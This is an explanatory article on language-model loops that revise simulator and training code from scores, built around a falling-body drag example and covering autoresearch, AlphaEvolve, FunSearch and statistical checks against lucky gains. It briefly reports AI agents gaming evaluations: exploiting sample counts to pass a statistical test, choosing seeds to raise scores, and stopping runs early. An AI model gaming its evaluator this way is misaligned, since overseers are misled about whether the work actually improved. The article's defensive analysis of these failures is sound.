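# Language-model loops that revise simulation code from numerical feedback, and how far to trust what they find

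## What the loop does and the terms needed to describe it

A revision loop is a way of improving a program automatically. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) reads the program and the numbers from its latest run, then proposes a change to the code. Ordinary software runs the changed program, scores it and returns the result to the model for its next proposal. This cycle may repeat a hundred times in a night. Programmers have applied the method to problems in pure mathematics, scripts that train neural networks and the scheduling of jobs in data centres. Researchers have also applied it to simulators, the programs scientists and engineers use to compute how a heart, a material or a falling stone will behave.

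When a simulator's score rises, the revised code may give a better account of the system, give the same account with better-chosen constants, or improve only on the score. Most of the dispute about these loops is over which of these happened in a given run, and stating that question precisely requires some terms.

### Simulators, parameters and structure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* cautions that no single definition of a simulation may suit every discipline. A narrow one is enough for revision loops: a simulator is a program that computes how a system behaves from stated assumptions about its mechanisms. *SimAuthor* (Wang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for its own system, in which a language model writes and revises simulators of heart sounds, breathing and other biomedical signals. Requiring stated assumptions about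 mechanisms excludes a neural network trained on recordings, which can also produce realistic heartbeats but contains no explicit claim about murmurs or timing that a cardiologist could read and dispute.

Take a body dropped from rest through air. Its speed v really follows the law v' = g − kv², where v' is the rate at which the speed changes, g is 9.81 m/s² and the drag grows with the square of the speed. The body stops accelerating when kv² equals g. Let that terminal speed be 20 m/s, which makes k about 0.0245 per metre. The programmer does not know this law and has assumed that drag grows in proportion to speed, v' = g − cv:

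```
g, c = 9.81, 0.49
v, dt = 0.0, 0.01
for step in range(500):
    v = v + dt * (g - c * v)
```

The program adds up small changes in speed, a hundredth of a second at a time, for five seconds.

A parameter is a constant in the program whose value can change while the program's form stays the same. Here g, c and dt are parameters. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (2019) treats a simulator's parameters as describing the underlying mechanism, which g and c do, but the step length dt doesn't correspond to anything in the world. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between physical parameters and those without direct physical meaning. Many simulators also draw random numbers as they run, for example to set the timing of each heartbeat or to add noise to the recording. These numbers are not parameters, but the constants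 that set their spread are.

A structural change is an edit that alters the program's form, such as a new equation, state variable, mechanism or algorithm. Replacing `c * v` with `k * v * v` is structural even though the number of constants stays the same, whereas changing c from 0.49 to 0.40 is tuning. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) prints three simulators of a slowly fading, oscillating signal, all written by a language model and sharing an interface. They differ in the curve the oscillations follow as they fade, which is exponential, Gaussian (a bell curve) or a power law. These differences are structural because no setting of the exponential program's decay rate turns it into either of the others.

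Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers*, express this distinction by writing a physics simulator as Φ(θ; E), where E is the expression, such as the law that relates a material's deformation to its stress, and θ is the set of numbers inside it. In one example, they give a language model code for a purely linear material and ask it to revise the code until it reproduces the motion of a highly nonlinear one. The falling body is a smaller case of the same problem, where E is the drag law and θ includes c.

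### Calibration and what it leaves over

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a fixed simulator matches data. For the falling body, this means searching for the best c without changing the drag law. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a language model does the search. After each round of results, it returns a short explanation and a new set of parameter values within fixed bounds, and the surrounding application runs the simulator. The language model cannot correct a wrong law because it never changes the code.

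Under linear drag, c sets both the falling body's terminal speed, g/c, and the time it takes to get near that speed, so choosing c to fit one makes the other wrong. With c at 0.49 per second, the terminal speed is correct at 20 m/s, but two seconds after release the simulated body is falling at 12.5 m/s and the real one at 15.1 m/s. Lowering c to 0.28 per second makes the speeds at two seconds nearly agree, but raises the simulated terminal speed to 35 m/s.

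Statisticians call the remainder model discrepancy. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes the most widely cited way of handling it, which Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001. In that framework

observation = y(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where y is the simulator's output for input x and parameters θ, ε is measurement noise, and δ is the systematic difference that remains even at the best-fitting θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent δ by a flexible smooth function and estimate it together with θ. The corrected output agrees better with reality, and the program underneath is as wrong as it was. A revision loop goes at the same gap from the other side, by rewriting the code until δ has little left to absorb.

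Leaving δ out altogether causes a different problem. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) uses a falling feather as an example to introduce statistical models. If gravity is the only force, the feather takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall from height h, and g is the parameter to infer. Suppose a real feather takes three seconds to fall two metres. Calibration then returns a g of 0.44 m/s², less than a twentieth of the true value, because only g can change to compensate for the missing air resistance. Further measurements would narrow the error bars around the wrong number. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) cites Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's statistical treatment of this effect and reports that AI agents made the same confident error when they estimated thermal properties with an imperfect simulator.

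Calibration is one step in a longer cycle, which Delaunoy takes from the statistician George Box: build a model, infer its unknown constants, criticise it by comparing its predictions with data, and build again. A mismatch can be evidence against the value of a constant or against the form of the law. Computers have long done the inference step. Delaunoy says the building step takes some creativity and intuition, and in a revision loop a language model does this step.

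### One turn of the loop

The fixed software around the model is the harness. Each version of the program in a run is a candidate. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and computes the objective, the number the loop is meant to raise or lower. For the falling body, the evaluator could compare simulated and measured speeds every tenth of a second, and the objective could be the root-mean-square difference between them in metres per second, with lower values better.

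*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Google DeepMind system, describes one turn of the loop in six lines of pseudo-code. The harness picks a stored candidate to revise and a few others for inspiration, then builds a prompt from their code and scores. The model replies with a diff, which gives the lines to find and the lines to put in their place. In the falling-body program, the diff might replace `g - c * v` with `g - k * v * v` and add a line that defines k. The harness applies the diff, has the evaluator run the new candidate, and stores the candidate with its results.

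The information given to the model varies considerably between harnesses. In SimAuthor, the evaluator produces a score, which the harness uses to choose candidates, and a discrepancy report, which gives the model a structured account of where simulated and real signals differ. Some prompts include explicit requests to change the simulator's form. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a simulator with "substantial structural differences from prior examples".

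The loop then keeps or discards the edit. A candidate that crashes is discarded, but in SimAuthor it still counts toward the run's 100 attempts. In the simplest harnesses, a candidate that runs replaces its parent if it scores better and is discarded otherwise. SimAuthor instead keeps every working candidate in a pool and returns more often to the high scorers, so poor edits are rarely used again. In both cases, the score depends on the law's form and its constants together. If the model proposes quadratic drag but guesses k at 0.1, the simulated body's speed levels off at about 10 m/s, and the correct law scores worse than a wrong law with well-tuned constants.

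The model controls only part of the loop, less than the term "AI scientist" suggests. In the system Wang and colleagues describe, a single call to the model determines only what to write next. The harness selects which candidate to revise, what evidence about it to show the model, and what to carry forward from earlier attempts. Two loops that use the same model can therefore perform differently because of their harnesses.

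### Where tuning ends and structure begins

If the programmer had written the drag term as `k * v**n`, with n = 1 set at the top of the file, going from linear to quadratic drag would mean changing n from 1 to 2. The physics of the correction would be the same as before, but the edit would change a parameter, so a numerical optimiser could find it without any knowledge of drag.

Real code contains many such cases. In *autoresearch*, a small set-up in which an AI agent edits the training script of a language model, the constant DEPTH sets the number of layers in the network and defaults to 8. Karpathy (2026), who wrote it, calls DEPTH the "primary single knob" for the model's complexity, and the script computes many other quantities from it. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, collected the script's tunable settings mechanically,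 by taking every top-level name in capitals that has a literal value. The resulting 14 settings include DEPTH, which they allowed to range from 4 to 24, and the pattern of short-range and long-range attention across the layers, which has six options. Both alter the form of the network. In an illustration in the AlphaEvolve paper, a model deepens an image classifier from three blocks to six by writing new lines of code, so making the network deeper is a structural change there but a parameter change in *autoresearch*.

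So far, a parameter has meant any value the code exposes as a constant, because an optimiser can change those values without anyone rewriting the program. This definition affects any count of how much of a loop's progress was structural. Wang and colleagues begin their count by masking the numbers in the old and new code. If the two versions then look identical, they mark the edit as a change of constants, and a second language model judges whether the program's behaviour changed in kind. With masking alone, a change in DEPTH from 8 to 24 would count as tuning. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, sort edits into nine types, including hyperparameter tuning and architectural change, and allow one edit to carry several labels. The two schemes are unlikely to agree on every edit, and a figure from either means little unless one also knows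 what program the loop started from.

### From genetic programming to autoresearch

Improving programs by variation and selection is older than language models. Genetic programming, which John Koza did much to establish around 1990, made random changes to programs and swapped pieces between the better ones. Its weakness is that random changes usually break working code. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are far more likely to produce code that runs and to serve some purpose.

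*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, published online in *Nature*, December 2023) made the combination famous with a system called FunSearch. The user supplied an evaluator and a program skeleton, and the language model rewrote one crucial function inside the skeleton. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of that function, sorted by score. The pool of programs was divided into "islands" that evolved separately, a technique from genetic algorithms. The harness periodically cleared the worst half of the islands and refilled them with programs from the others. After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch had a program that builds a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, no three of which sum to zero. This was the largest such "cap set" then known.

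AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it in the same evolutionary terms, with the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the fitness function. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and required each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve could evolve hundreds of lines, spend hours on an evaluation, and needed thousands of samples instead of millions. For simulators, the smaller number of samples matters most, because at 20 minutes a run, a million candidates would take 38 years of processor time and a thousand would take two weeks.

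In March 2026, *autoresearch* reduced the method to a scale that one person could run overnight on one graphics processor. The agent edits one file and tries to lower one number. Fortune (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents could apply the same method to any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate".

### What carries over to simulators

Karpathy's view implies that the kind of program hardly matters, and it has some merit. The harness runs each candidate program and gets back a number, whatever the program does. We can therefore use a training script or a packing problem, where runs take little compute, to study whether a language model chooses constants well, wastes attempts and learns from past results. We should learn something about simulators from the answers. The reasons for a rising score should also be similarly ambiguous. Pelleriti and colleagues, who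 worked on mathematical and competitive-programming tasks, list new algorithmic structure, retuning, the recombination of ideas the model already had, and overfitting to the evaluator as possible sources of a gain, and all four can occur in a simulator.

The analogy is much weaker when it comes to what a good score shows. FunSearch's evaluator checks that no three vectors sum to zero, so a set of 512 that passes is a cap set, whatever program built it. In a training script, the objective measures how well the network predicts text it was not trained on, which is at least close to what the user wants. A simulator is meant to get the mechanisms right as well as score well, but no evaluator checks the mechanisms. SimAuthor's evaluators compare simulated signals with between 37 and 96 real recordings per task, and Wang and colleagues say that agreement with the recordings does not establish physiological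 or mechanistic fidelity.

If measurements of the falling body cover only the first half-second, when the body is still slow and drag has barely begun to act, a linear-drag simulator with c at about 0.079 stays within 0.02 m/s of the true speed throughout. Most instruments could not detect an error that small. But the simulator predicts a terminal speed of 124 m/s, six times the real one.

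## Setting up a run: what may be edited, what is fixed, and which edits are kept

Before a run, a person chooses the starting program, the files the model may change, the evaluator and data it may not change, the time for each trial, the number of trials, and what to tell the model about the problem. These choices can limit what the loop finds. For example, if the measurements cover only half a second of a body's fall, no edit to the drag law can make up for the missing data. The harness also needs a rule for choosing which candidate to revise next and a rule for accepting a better score as an improvement. Karpathy's *autoresearch* is a convenient worked case because nearly all of these decisions are in three short files.

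### The starting program and the editable file

The starting program in *autoresearch* is the training script, `train.py`. Karpathy simplified it from nanochat, a larger project for training small chat models. Kahn (2026) puts its length at 630 lines in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. In the first trial, the agent runs the script unchanged to get a baseline.

A gain means more when the baseline is good. Almost any sensible edit improves a careless program, and a 20% improvement may only bring it up to what a competent programmer would have written. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 contest among 18 AI models to train a small GPT in the fewest steps, started every agent from a baseline that human competitors had already tuned. The equivalent for a simulator is a program whose constants are already calibrated. Otherwise, the loop uses its early trials to calibrate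 them, and the score can rise steeply with no change to the physics.

The agent may change anything in `train.py`, including the network, the optimiser and the batch size. It may not touch the scoring code or install new packages. Karpathy limits edits to a single file to keep the scope manageable and let a person review the changes.

Deciding which code the model may edit takes more thought with a simulator, because numerical errors can hide physical ones. In the falling-body program, the drag expression and its constants are the obvious parts to make editable. If the model may also change the time step, dt, it can improve the match without correcting the drag law. With c at 0.49, raising dt from 0.01 seconds to 1 second lifts the linear law's speed after two seconds from 12.5 m/s to 14.8, close to the true 15.1, and leaves the terminal speed correct. The coarse step introduces an error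 that offsets most of the error in the law. An evaluator that compares speeds at whole seconds would score this edit as a large improvement. It is safer to keep the time-stepping code fixed, with a step small enough that halving it does not change the results.

### The evaluator and the data

The file `prepare.py` holds what must stay the same from trial to trial: the training text, the validation text, the code that splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and the scoring function. The objective is validation bits per byte. The trained network assigns a probability p to each token of the validation text, given the text before it, and the evaluator computes

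bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the tokens and B is the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better. Averaging over tokens would penalise a network with a larger vocabulary, which makes fewer but harder predictions. Dividing by bytes removes that effect, so Karpathy can compare networks of different designs fairly.

nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's record of how fast people can train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, shows why the data must stay fixed too. In early March 2026 Karpathy switched nanochat to a different training dataset, and from then on its bits per byte were no longer comparable with those of the three earlier records. The same notes recommend bits per byte over CORE, a composite of 22 tests, because it varies less between identical runs. A loop makes hundreds of close comparisons, so a steady objective is worth a lot even if a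 noisier one is nearer to what the user finally wants.

*autoresearch* protects `prepare.py` with a line of text telling the agent not to modify it. Prime Intellect enforced its rules in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access, and to claim a record it had to run a script that trained the model eight times on random seeds it could not change. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of draws.) A frozen checker then read the eight results. Prime Intellect added these constraints after agents in earlier runs exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

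### Time per trial and number of trials

Every *autoresearch* trial trains for exactly five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. A larger network therefore gets fewer training steps, and an edit that speeds up the code gets more. Karpathy says this makes any two trials on the same machine comparable and lets the search find the best model for that machine in that time. Results from different machines, however, cannot be compared. On Apple computers, according to an adaptation of Karpathy's instructions, a four-layer network typically beats the default eight-layer one because it fits more steps into the five minutes.

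A short trial can also favour edits that would lose in a longer one. One Hacker News user gave the example of a change that speeds up the first five minutes and then stops the model improving. Another suggested fitting a curve to each trial's progress, extrapolating it, and sometimes giving old candidates a longer run. If the agent decides when to stop a trial, it may stop too early. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a May experiment of about 10,000 training runs in which OpenAI's Codex agent sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished coming down. Much of the final improvement usually comes while the rate is falling.

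A fixed training time makes little sense for most simulators. The simulation covers a set period, such as five seconds of falling, and computing it faster does not make it more accurate, so a time-out is enough. In *autoresearch*, which has both, the agent kills any trial that exceeds ten minutes and counts it as a failure.

Five-minute trials allow about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. Later experiments usually yield less improvement. *Rehearse* (2026) analyzes logs from a loop called AutoSOTA, in which 70% of edits improved the score during the first two iterations and 43% did from the sixth onward. The average improvement from a successful edit also fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a loop that stops when the score has risen by less than a set amount for several versions in a row. Karpathy instead instructs the agent never to stop until a person interrupts it.

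Stopping early can be a mistake when the model is strong. In the August contest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of training steps from 3,290 to 3,010 in its first 24 hours and to 2,726 after almost nine days. But a single long run is a poor guide to what a loop can do. *Rehearse* reports five runs of an ordinary loop on a forecasting task, each 100 experiments long. One run cut the error by 60%, and three of the others by only 31 to 33%. Five runs of 100 experiments therefore show more about the loop than one run of 500, though the long run may well find the better program.

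### The first long run

For the first long run, Karpathy used a private version of *autoresearch* on a 12-layer nanochat model. According to Kahn, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and measured how long it took on eight graphics processors to match GPT-2's CORE score. According to nanochat's notes, dated 9 March 2026, this time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and all the improvements in the new version came from the agent.

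Most of the saving came from training for less time. The model learned faster with the improved recipe, so Karpathy could cut the training text from 9.5 tokens per parameter to 8.7, about 8%, and still reach the target.

The score is noisy, so the margin by which each version passed matters. Karpathy trained the older version seven times with identical settings, and its CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven runs missed the target of 0.2565, and the mean of all seven exceeded it by 0.0006, about a third of the standard error. The new version averaged 0.2690 over five runs, comfortably above the target. Karpathy did not shorten the training further because the validation loss passed by a much smaller margin.

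This is good evidence that the 20 changes together were a real improvement, because they still helped on a model twice as deep as the one the agent had worked on, and on tests other than the validation text. But the leaderboard compares the two complete versions and gives no figure for any single change.

### What to tell the model

The human edits the third file, `program.md`, which contains the instructions. The default version explains the rules of the loop but offers almost no advice about how to train a network well. Karpathy kept it bare on purpose and expected users to improve it.

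That choice affected what the agent tried. In March 2026 a Hacker News user wrote that *autoresearch* mostly reinvented hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings of a training script. Karpathy called this wrong and short-sighted, since the agent learns from earlier trials and can change the code in any way it likes. But Karpathy also conceded that the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning in absence of more specific instructions", and had briefly considered naming the project "autotune". (Whether a classical optimiser would have done that tuning better is a separate question, which later experiments tested directly.)

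When asked for examples beyond tuning, Karpathy described a second round with new instructions for the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small GPT quickly. The agent again produced "a bunch of tuning", but it also wrote new architecture components, some of which helped, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Karpathy reports no comparable run without the hint, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from it.

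Prime Intellect's two experiments, which used different models and rules, suggest different answers about how much outside knowledge to supply. In May, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did well while they could read other competitors' code, but neither agent improved on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. In August, the organisers cut off internet access entirely and had the impression that this made the models slightly more creative, although no run produced a fundamentally new method.

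How much help to put in the prompt depends on what the run is for. Telling the model that drag often grows with the square of speed nearly gives away the answer to the falling-body problem, which spoils a test of whether the model can discover the law. If the aim is a good simulator, there is no reason to leave the hint out.

### Choosing which candidate to revise next

*autoresearch* uses the simplest search rule, called greedy search or hill climbing, which keeps an edit only if it improves the score. The agent records each edit in the version-control system git and restores the previous version of the file if the score does not improve. Karpathy's instructions qualify this rule with a preference for simple code: an improvement of 0.001 bits per byte is probably not worth keeping if it adds 20 lines of ugly code, but it is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code.

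Greedy search can discard a good idea because its constants are bad. If the model proposes quadratic drag with a poor guess for k, the agent reverts the whole edit, including the correct law. Only an entry in the experiment log remains, though a capable model can use it. In the August contest, Prime Intellect found that weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one failed run and treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models revisited failed ideas whenever the rest of the program had changed. Claude Fable 5 also tested pairs of edits that were each harmful alone but helpful together. A search that makes one edit at a time and keeps only improvements can never reach such pairs.

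Running many trials at once is another way to see such combinations. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on several clouds, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for *autoresearch*. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, many of them in grids of 10 to 13, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte. In one batch it tried six network widths and saw the trend immediately. A Hacker News user pointed out that the 16 GPUs used twice as much compute as a single GPU to reach the same result, since they took an eighth of the time. Another added that an agent can run the same grid one trial after another. If batches find better programs for the same number of trials, the agent must be making poor use of what it learns between trials when it runs them one at a time.

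An archive, such as FunSearch's islands or SimAuthor's pool, keeps mediocre candidates available as later parents. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) develops navigation methods for a four-legged robot in eleven completely separate streams that run in parallel. Five streams each work on one existing family of methods, and the other six combine, replace or tune those families. Each experiment changes one thing in a named parent, so a person can trace where any gain came from. Separation keeps new ideas from having to compete with mature ones, but each stream gets only an eleventh of the budget.

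Tree-style selection uses a formula to decide how long to persist with each candidate. Every program is a node in a tree, and its revisions are its children. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) uses a version of PUCT, a rule from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The harness computes

PUCT(i) = R(i) + c · P(i) · √N / (1 + n(i))

for each stored program i and revises the one with the highest value.

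R(i) is the program's rank by score, scaled so that the worst program gets 0 and the best gets 1. Ranking prevents one candidate with an error of a million from squeezing all the others together at the top of the scale. N is the total number of visits in the search and n(i) is the number to program i, so the second term is large for programs the loop has rarely visited and shrinks as it visits them more. P(i) is a prior, a guess about how promising the program is before anyone has tried to extend it. AlphaZero gets this guess from a neural network. Without one, the simplest choice is to give each of m programs the same value, 1/m. The constant c sets how much weight rarely visited programs get compared with high-scoring ones.

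Suppose the archive holds five falling-body simulators, c is 1, each P is 0.2 and the search has made 16 visits. A well-tuned linear law has the best score, so R is 1, and the loop has revised it nine times. Its value is 1 + 0.2 × 4/10 = 1.08. The quadratic law with the bad constant ranks third, so R is 0.5, but the loop has never revised it. Its value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/1 = 1.30. The harness therefore picks the quadratic law, and the model can try to repair k. If the repair fails, the program's visit count goes up, its value falls below 1 and the harness picks a different program next.

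In the 2025 system, a visit to a program also counts as a visit to all its ancestors, so the harness treats a program with many descendants as well explored. With equal priors, the bonus for rarely visited programs also shrinks as the archive grows. If every trial adds one program and one visit, an unvisited program in an archive of m programs gets a bonus of about c/√m, which is 0.1 when m is 100 and c is 1. At that size, a program must rank in roughly the top tenth to compete, and the search is almost greedy. A user who wants exploration to continue for hundreds of trials has to raise c.

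*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) uses a language model, the "scientist", to make the choice. The scientist reads the logs of the tree, picks a parent and proposes several hypotheses. The harness draws one of them at random, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes and tests the code. Unlike a visit count, the logs can show why a candidate failed, so the scientist can distinguish a promising law with a wrong constant, which deserves another attempt, from a hopeless one. But such a model may dismiss an idea on weak evidence, as the weaker models did in the August contest. PUCT's guaranteed bonus for neglected programs gives some protection against that.

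### Telling an improvement from a lucky score

All of these rules rely on scores, which usually contain some luck. Suppose a model makes 100 edits that have no effect on quality, and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that all 100 scores are less than zσ above the average is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score is. The best score therefore has a median of 2.46σ above the average and a mean of 2.51σ above it, so the best of 100 useless edits will typically look about 2.5σ better than the starting program.

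A keep-if-better loop makes this luck look like steady progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates how many edits the loop would accept if none were better than the starting program. The second program scored has a one-in-two chance of having the best score so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on, so the expected number of acceptances over N edits is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1). The apparent gain in the table follows from the same calculation as the 2.5σ above.

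| Useless edits tried | Edits accepted, on average | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 2.0σ | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.5σ | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2σ | 0 |

By this formula, the loop would accept about six of 700 useless edits. The agent in Karpathy's first long run found 20 useful changes, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them, though it could explain a few.

Averaging each trial over several seeds reduces the noise. Suppose the falling-body simulator includes random gusts of wind, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s across seeds. With one run each, the best of 100 useless edits looks about 0.125 m/s better. Averaging eight runs per edit divides the noise by √8, so the false gain drops to 0.044 m/s, but the number of runs rises from 100 to 800.

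Re-scoring only the best candidates takes fewer runs. The harness runs all 100 candidates once, then runs the top ten on eight new seeds each, for a total of 180 runs. If none of the ten is a real improvement, the best of them now looks only about 0.027 m/s better. The new average must leave out the first score, because choosing the top ten by that score favors candidates that scored well by luck. Running the final winner on another set of fresh seeds gives an estimate free of this selection effect. The first run can still eliminate a small real improvement that drew a bad seed.

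Requiring a minimum margin keeps the harness from accepting gains that luck could easily produce. The August contest's nominal target was a validation loss of 3.28, but the frozen checker required the average of eight runs to be below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose the gap so that a recipe with an expected loss of exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts, which implies a σ of roughly 0.0013 for a single run. The stricter test raised the baseline from 3,250 steps to 3,290. An agent that submits 100 recipes with an expected loss of 3.28 still has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one through.

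Requiring a margin also rejects some real improvements. Suppose the current program's quality is known precisely and an edit improves it by σ. If the harness requires a gain of 3σ from a single run, the edit passes about 2% of the time. With eight runs and a margin of 3σ/√8, the false-acceptance rate is the same, but the edit passes about 43% of the time. Often only small improvements remain late in a run, so it is sensible to store near misses and test several together. Prime Intellect observed that weaker models discarded small gains that fell short of the margin on their own, while in the best traces the model kept weak signals until it could validate them.

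Comparing two candidates on the same seeds can save many runs. If both simulators face the same gusts, much of the luck cancels when the harness subtracts one score from the other. With r shared seeds and a correlation ρ between the two candidates' scores, the difference has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)/r).

At ρ = 0.9, this is as precise as using ten times as many unrelated seeds. In 42 of about 100 runs in the August contest, the model found that repeating the same recipe on the same seed still changed the loss slightly, because graphics processors do not compute in the same order each time. This noise was much smaller than the difference between seeds, so several models rebuilt their testing around shared seeds.

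Structural edits can break the pairing between candidates in a simulator. If a new mechanism draws one extra random number per step, every later gust changes, and the two candidates no longer face the same weather. Giving each source of randomness its own generator prevents this. The seeds should also be kept in the evaluator, where the model can't edit them. Picard trained image classifiers with up to 10,000 different seeds and found it surprisingly easy to find one that did much better than average, so a model that can choose its seed can easily raise its score. Overgrid, a project that revises the playing policy in a simulated game, tests candidates on the same map, seed and starting position, then checks whether the better one still leads on new seeds.

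Some edits will still be accepted by luck, so it helps to try removing accepted edits one at a time. In May, Prime Intellect did this thoroughly for one of Claude's best recipes, with some retuning, and improved the record by about 20 steps because some accepted components were harmful. The agents rarely pruned this way unprompted, and pruning made up about 5% of all runs.

Running candidates on new seeds doesn't rule out a chance fit to the data. The measured speeds of the falling body contain instrument errors that are the same for every candidate, so a simulator that happens to fit those errors will fit them on every seed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) traces false acceptances to picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing repeatedly over many rounds, and letting earlier scores on the same data shape later proposals. Repeated runs only reduce the noise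 in each comparison, while the paper's acceptance rule, REUSE, is also meant to control the errors that build up across comparisons. *MAGNET* recommends the simpler precaution of reserving a separate test set for the final report.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* also suggests measuring the false gain directly with a null control, which means running the same loop again with shuffled feedback, or with edits that cannot help, and checking how much the score improves. For the falling body, the edits could rename variables and reorder independent lines. If 100 such edits lower the error by 0.1 m/s, a real run that lowers it by 0.12 m/s has improved the code very little.

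## From an error report to a code change

Repeated seeds and null controls can show whether an edit improved a program, but the language model first has to propose an edit worth testing. A score lets the harness rank candidates but provides little information about which lines to change, so many harnesses also report where the output went wrong. SimAuthor, which revises simulators of biomedical signals, provides the most direct evidence on how much these reports help.

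### Three programs with the same score

In the earlier falling-body example, the program with linear drag has the correct terminal speed of 20 m/s when c is 0.49 per second. If the evaluator compares simulated and true speeds at 1, 2 and 4 seconds after release, the root-mean-square error is 2.0 m/s. Two very different programs also have an error of 2.0 m/s. One has the correct quadratic law, but its k of 0.0165 per metre is a third too low. The other has the correct law and k, but a line meant to imitate the speed sensor subtracts 2 m/s from every reading.

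| Program | Error at 1 s | Error at 2 s | Error at 4 s | RMS error | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drag, c = 0.49 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −2.0 | 2.0 | New drag law |
| Quadratic drag, k = 0.0165 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +3.3 | 2.0 | Higher k |
| Quadratic drag, correct k, sensor offset | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | No offset |

The errors are simulated minus true speed, in m/s. The 2.0 alone does not show which edit to make. A model that receives no other feedback may still guess well, because it has the code and was probably trained on a lot of text about drag.

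The model can work out much of the answer from the signed errors. The program with linear drag has the right speed at release, falls behind by about 2.6 m/s, and catches up as both bodies approach 20 m/s. The terminal speed is right, so the drag at 20 m/s must be right. The simulated body takes too long to get there, so the drag at lower speeds must be too strong. Lowering c would weaken the drag at every speed and make the terminal speed wrong, so the drag has to rise more steeply with speed than a linear law allows. A stopwatch that started late would also make the real body look faster, but that gap would be widest at release and then shrink. The model still has to try more than one law, because drag that grows as v^1.5 or v³ would also be weaker than linear drag below 20 m/s.

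How the evaluator arranges the errors matters too. If it compared accelerations at equal speeds, the error would be kv² − cv, or about −1.8, −2.5, −1.8 and 0 m/s² at 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s. These values lie on a parabola in v, which nearly identifies the missing term. The drawback is that noise in the speed readings causes large errors in acceleration. An acceleration computed from two readings 0.1 seconds apart, each with a random error of 0.1 m/s, has an error of about 1.4 m/s², more than half the largest discrepancy.

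Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RISR*, built a system for finding equations around this problem. They point out that two equations with similar overall errors can need different corrections. Their system therefore looks at each residual r, the observed value minus the prediction p, in two ways. If the equation lacks an added term, r itself shows the shape of that term. If the equation needs multiplying by something, the useful quantity is r/p, which becomes unstable when p is near zero, so they use

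u = p·r / (p² + λ²),

where λ is 5% of the typical size of the predictions. A speed sensor that reads 2 m/s low gives a constant r, and one that reads 10% low gives a constant r/p.

Residual-informed search raised the share of equations accurate to within 1% from 7.75% to 36.43% on 129 problems from materials science, chemistry, biology and physics, using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. This gain can't be attributed to the residuals alone, because the same step added a separately trained generator of structural edits, and the comparison used a single seed. The complete system, which also fits the coefficients numerically, reached 63.57%. But only 13.18% of its equations could represent the true relationship under any choice of constants, so most of the accurate ones had the wrong form.

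### What the harness can send back

The table lists the main kinds of feedback, with an example of each for the falling body.

| Feedback | Example | What the model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | RMS error of 2.0 m/s | Whether the last edit helped |
| Signed errors by time or group | −1.3, −2.6 and −2.0 m/s at 1, 2 and 4 s | Which behaviour is wrong, and in which direction |
| Plot | Simulated and measured speeds on one graph | Odd shapes that no summary number captures |
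| Internal trace | Drag force at every step | Which calculation produced the error |
| Crash log | Speed became infinite at step 212 | Where the code broke |
| Earlier edits | Lowering c to 0.28 raised the terminal speed to 35 m/s | What has already failed, and what may be worth reusing |

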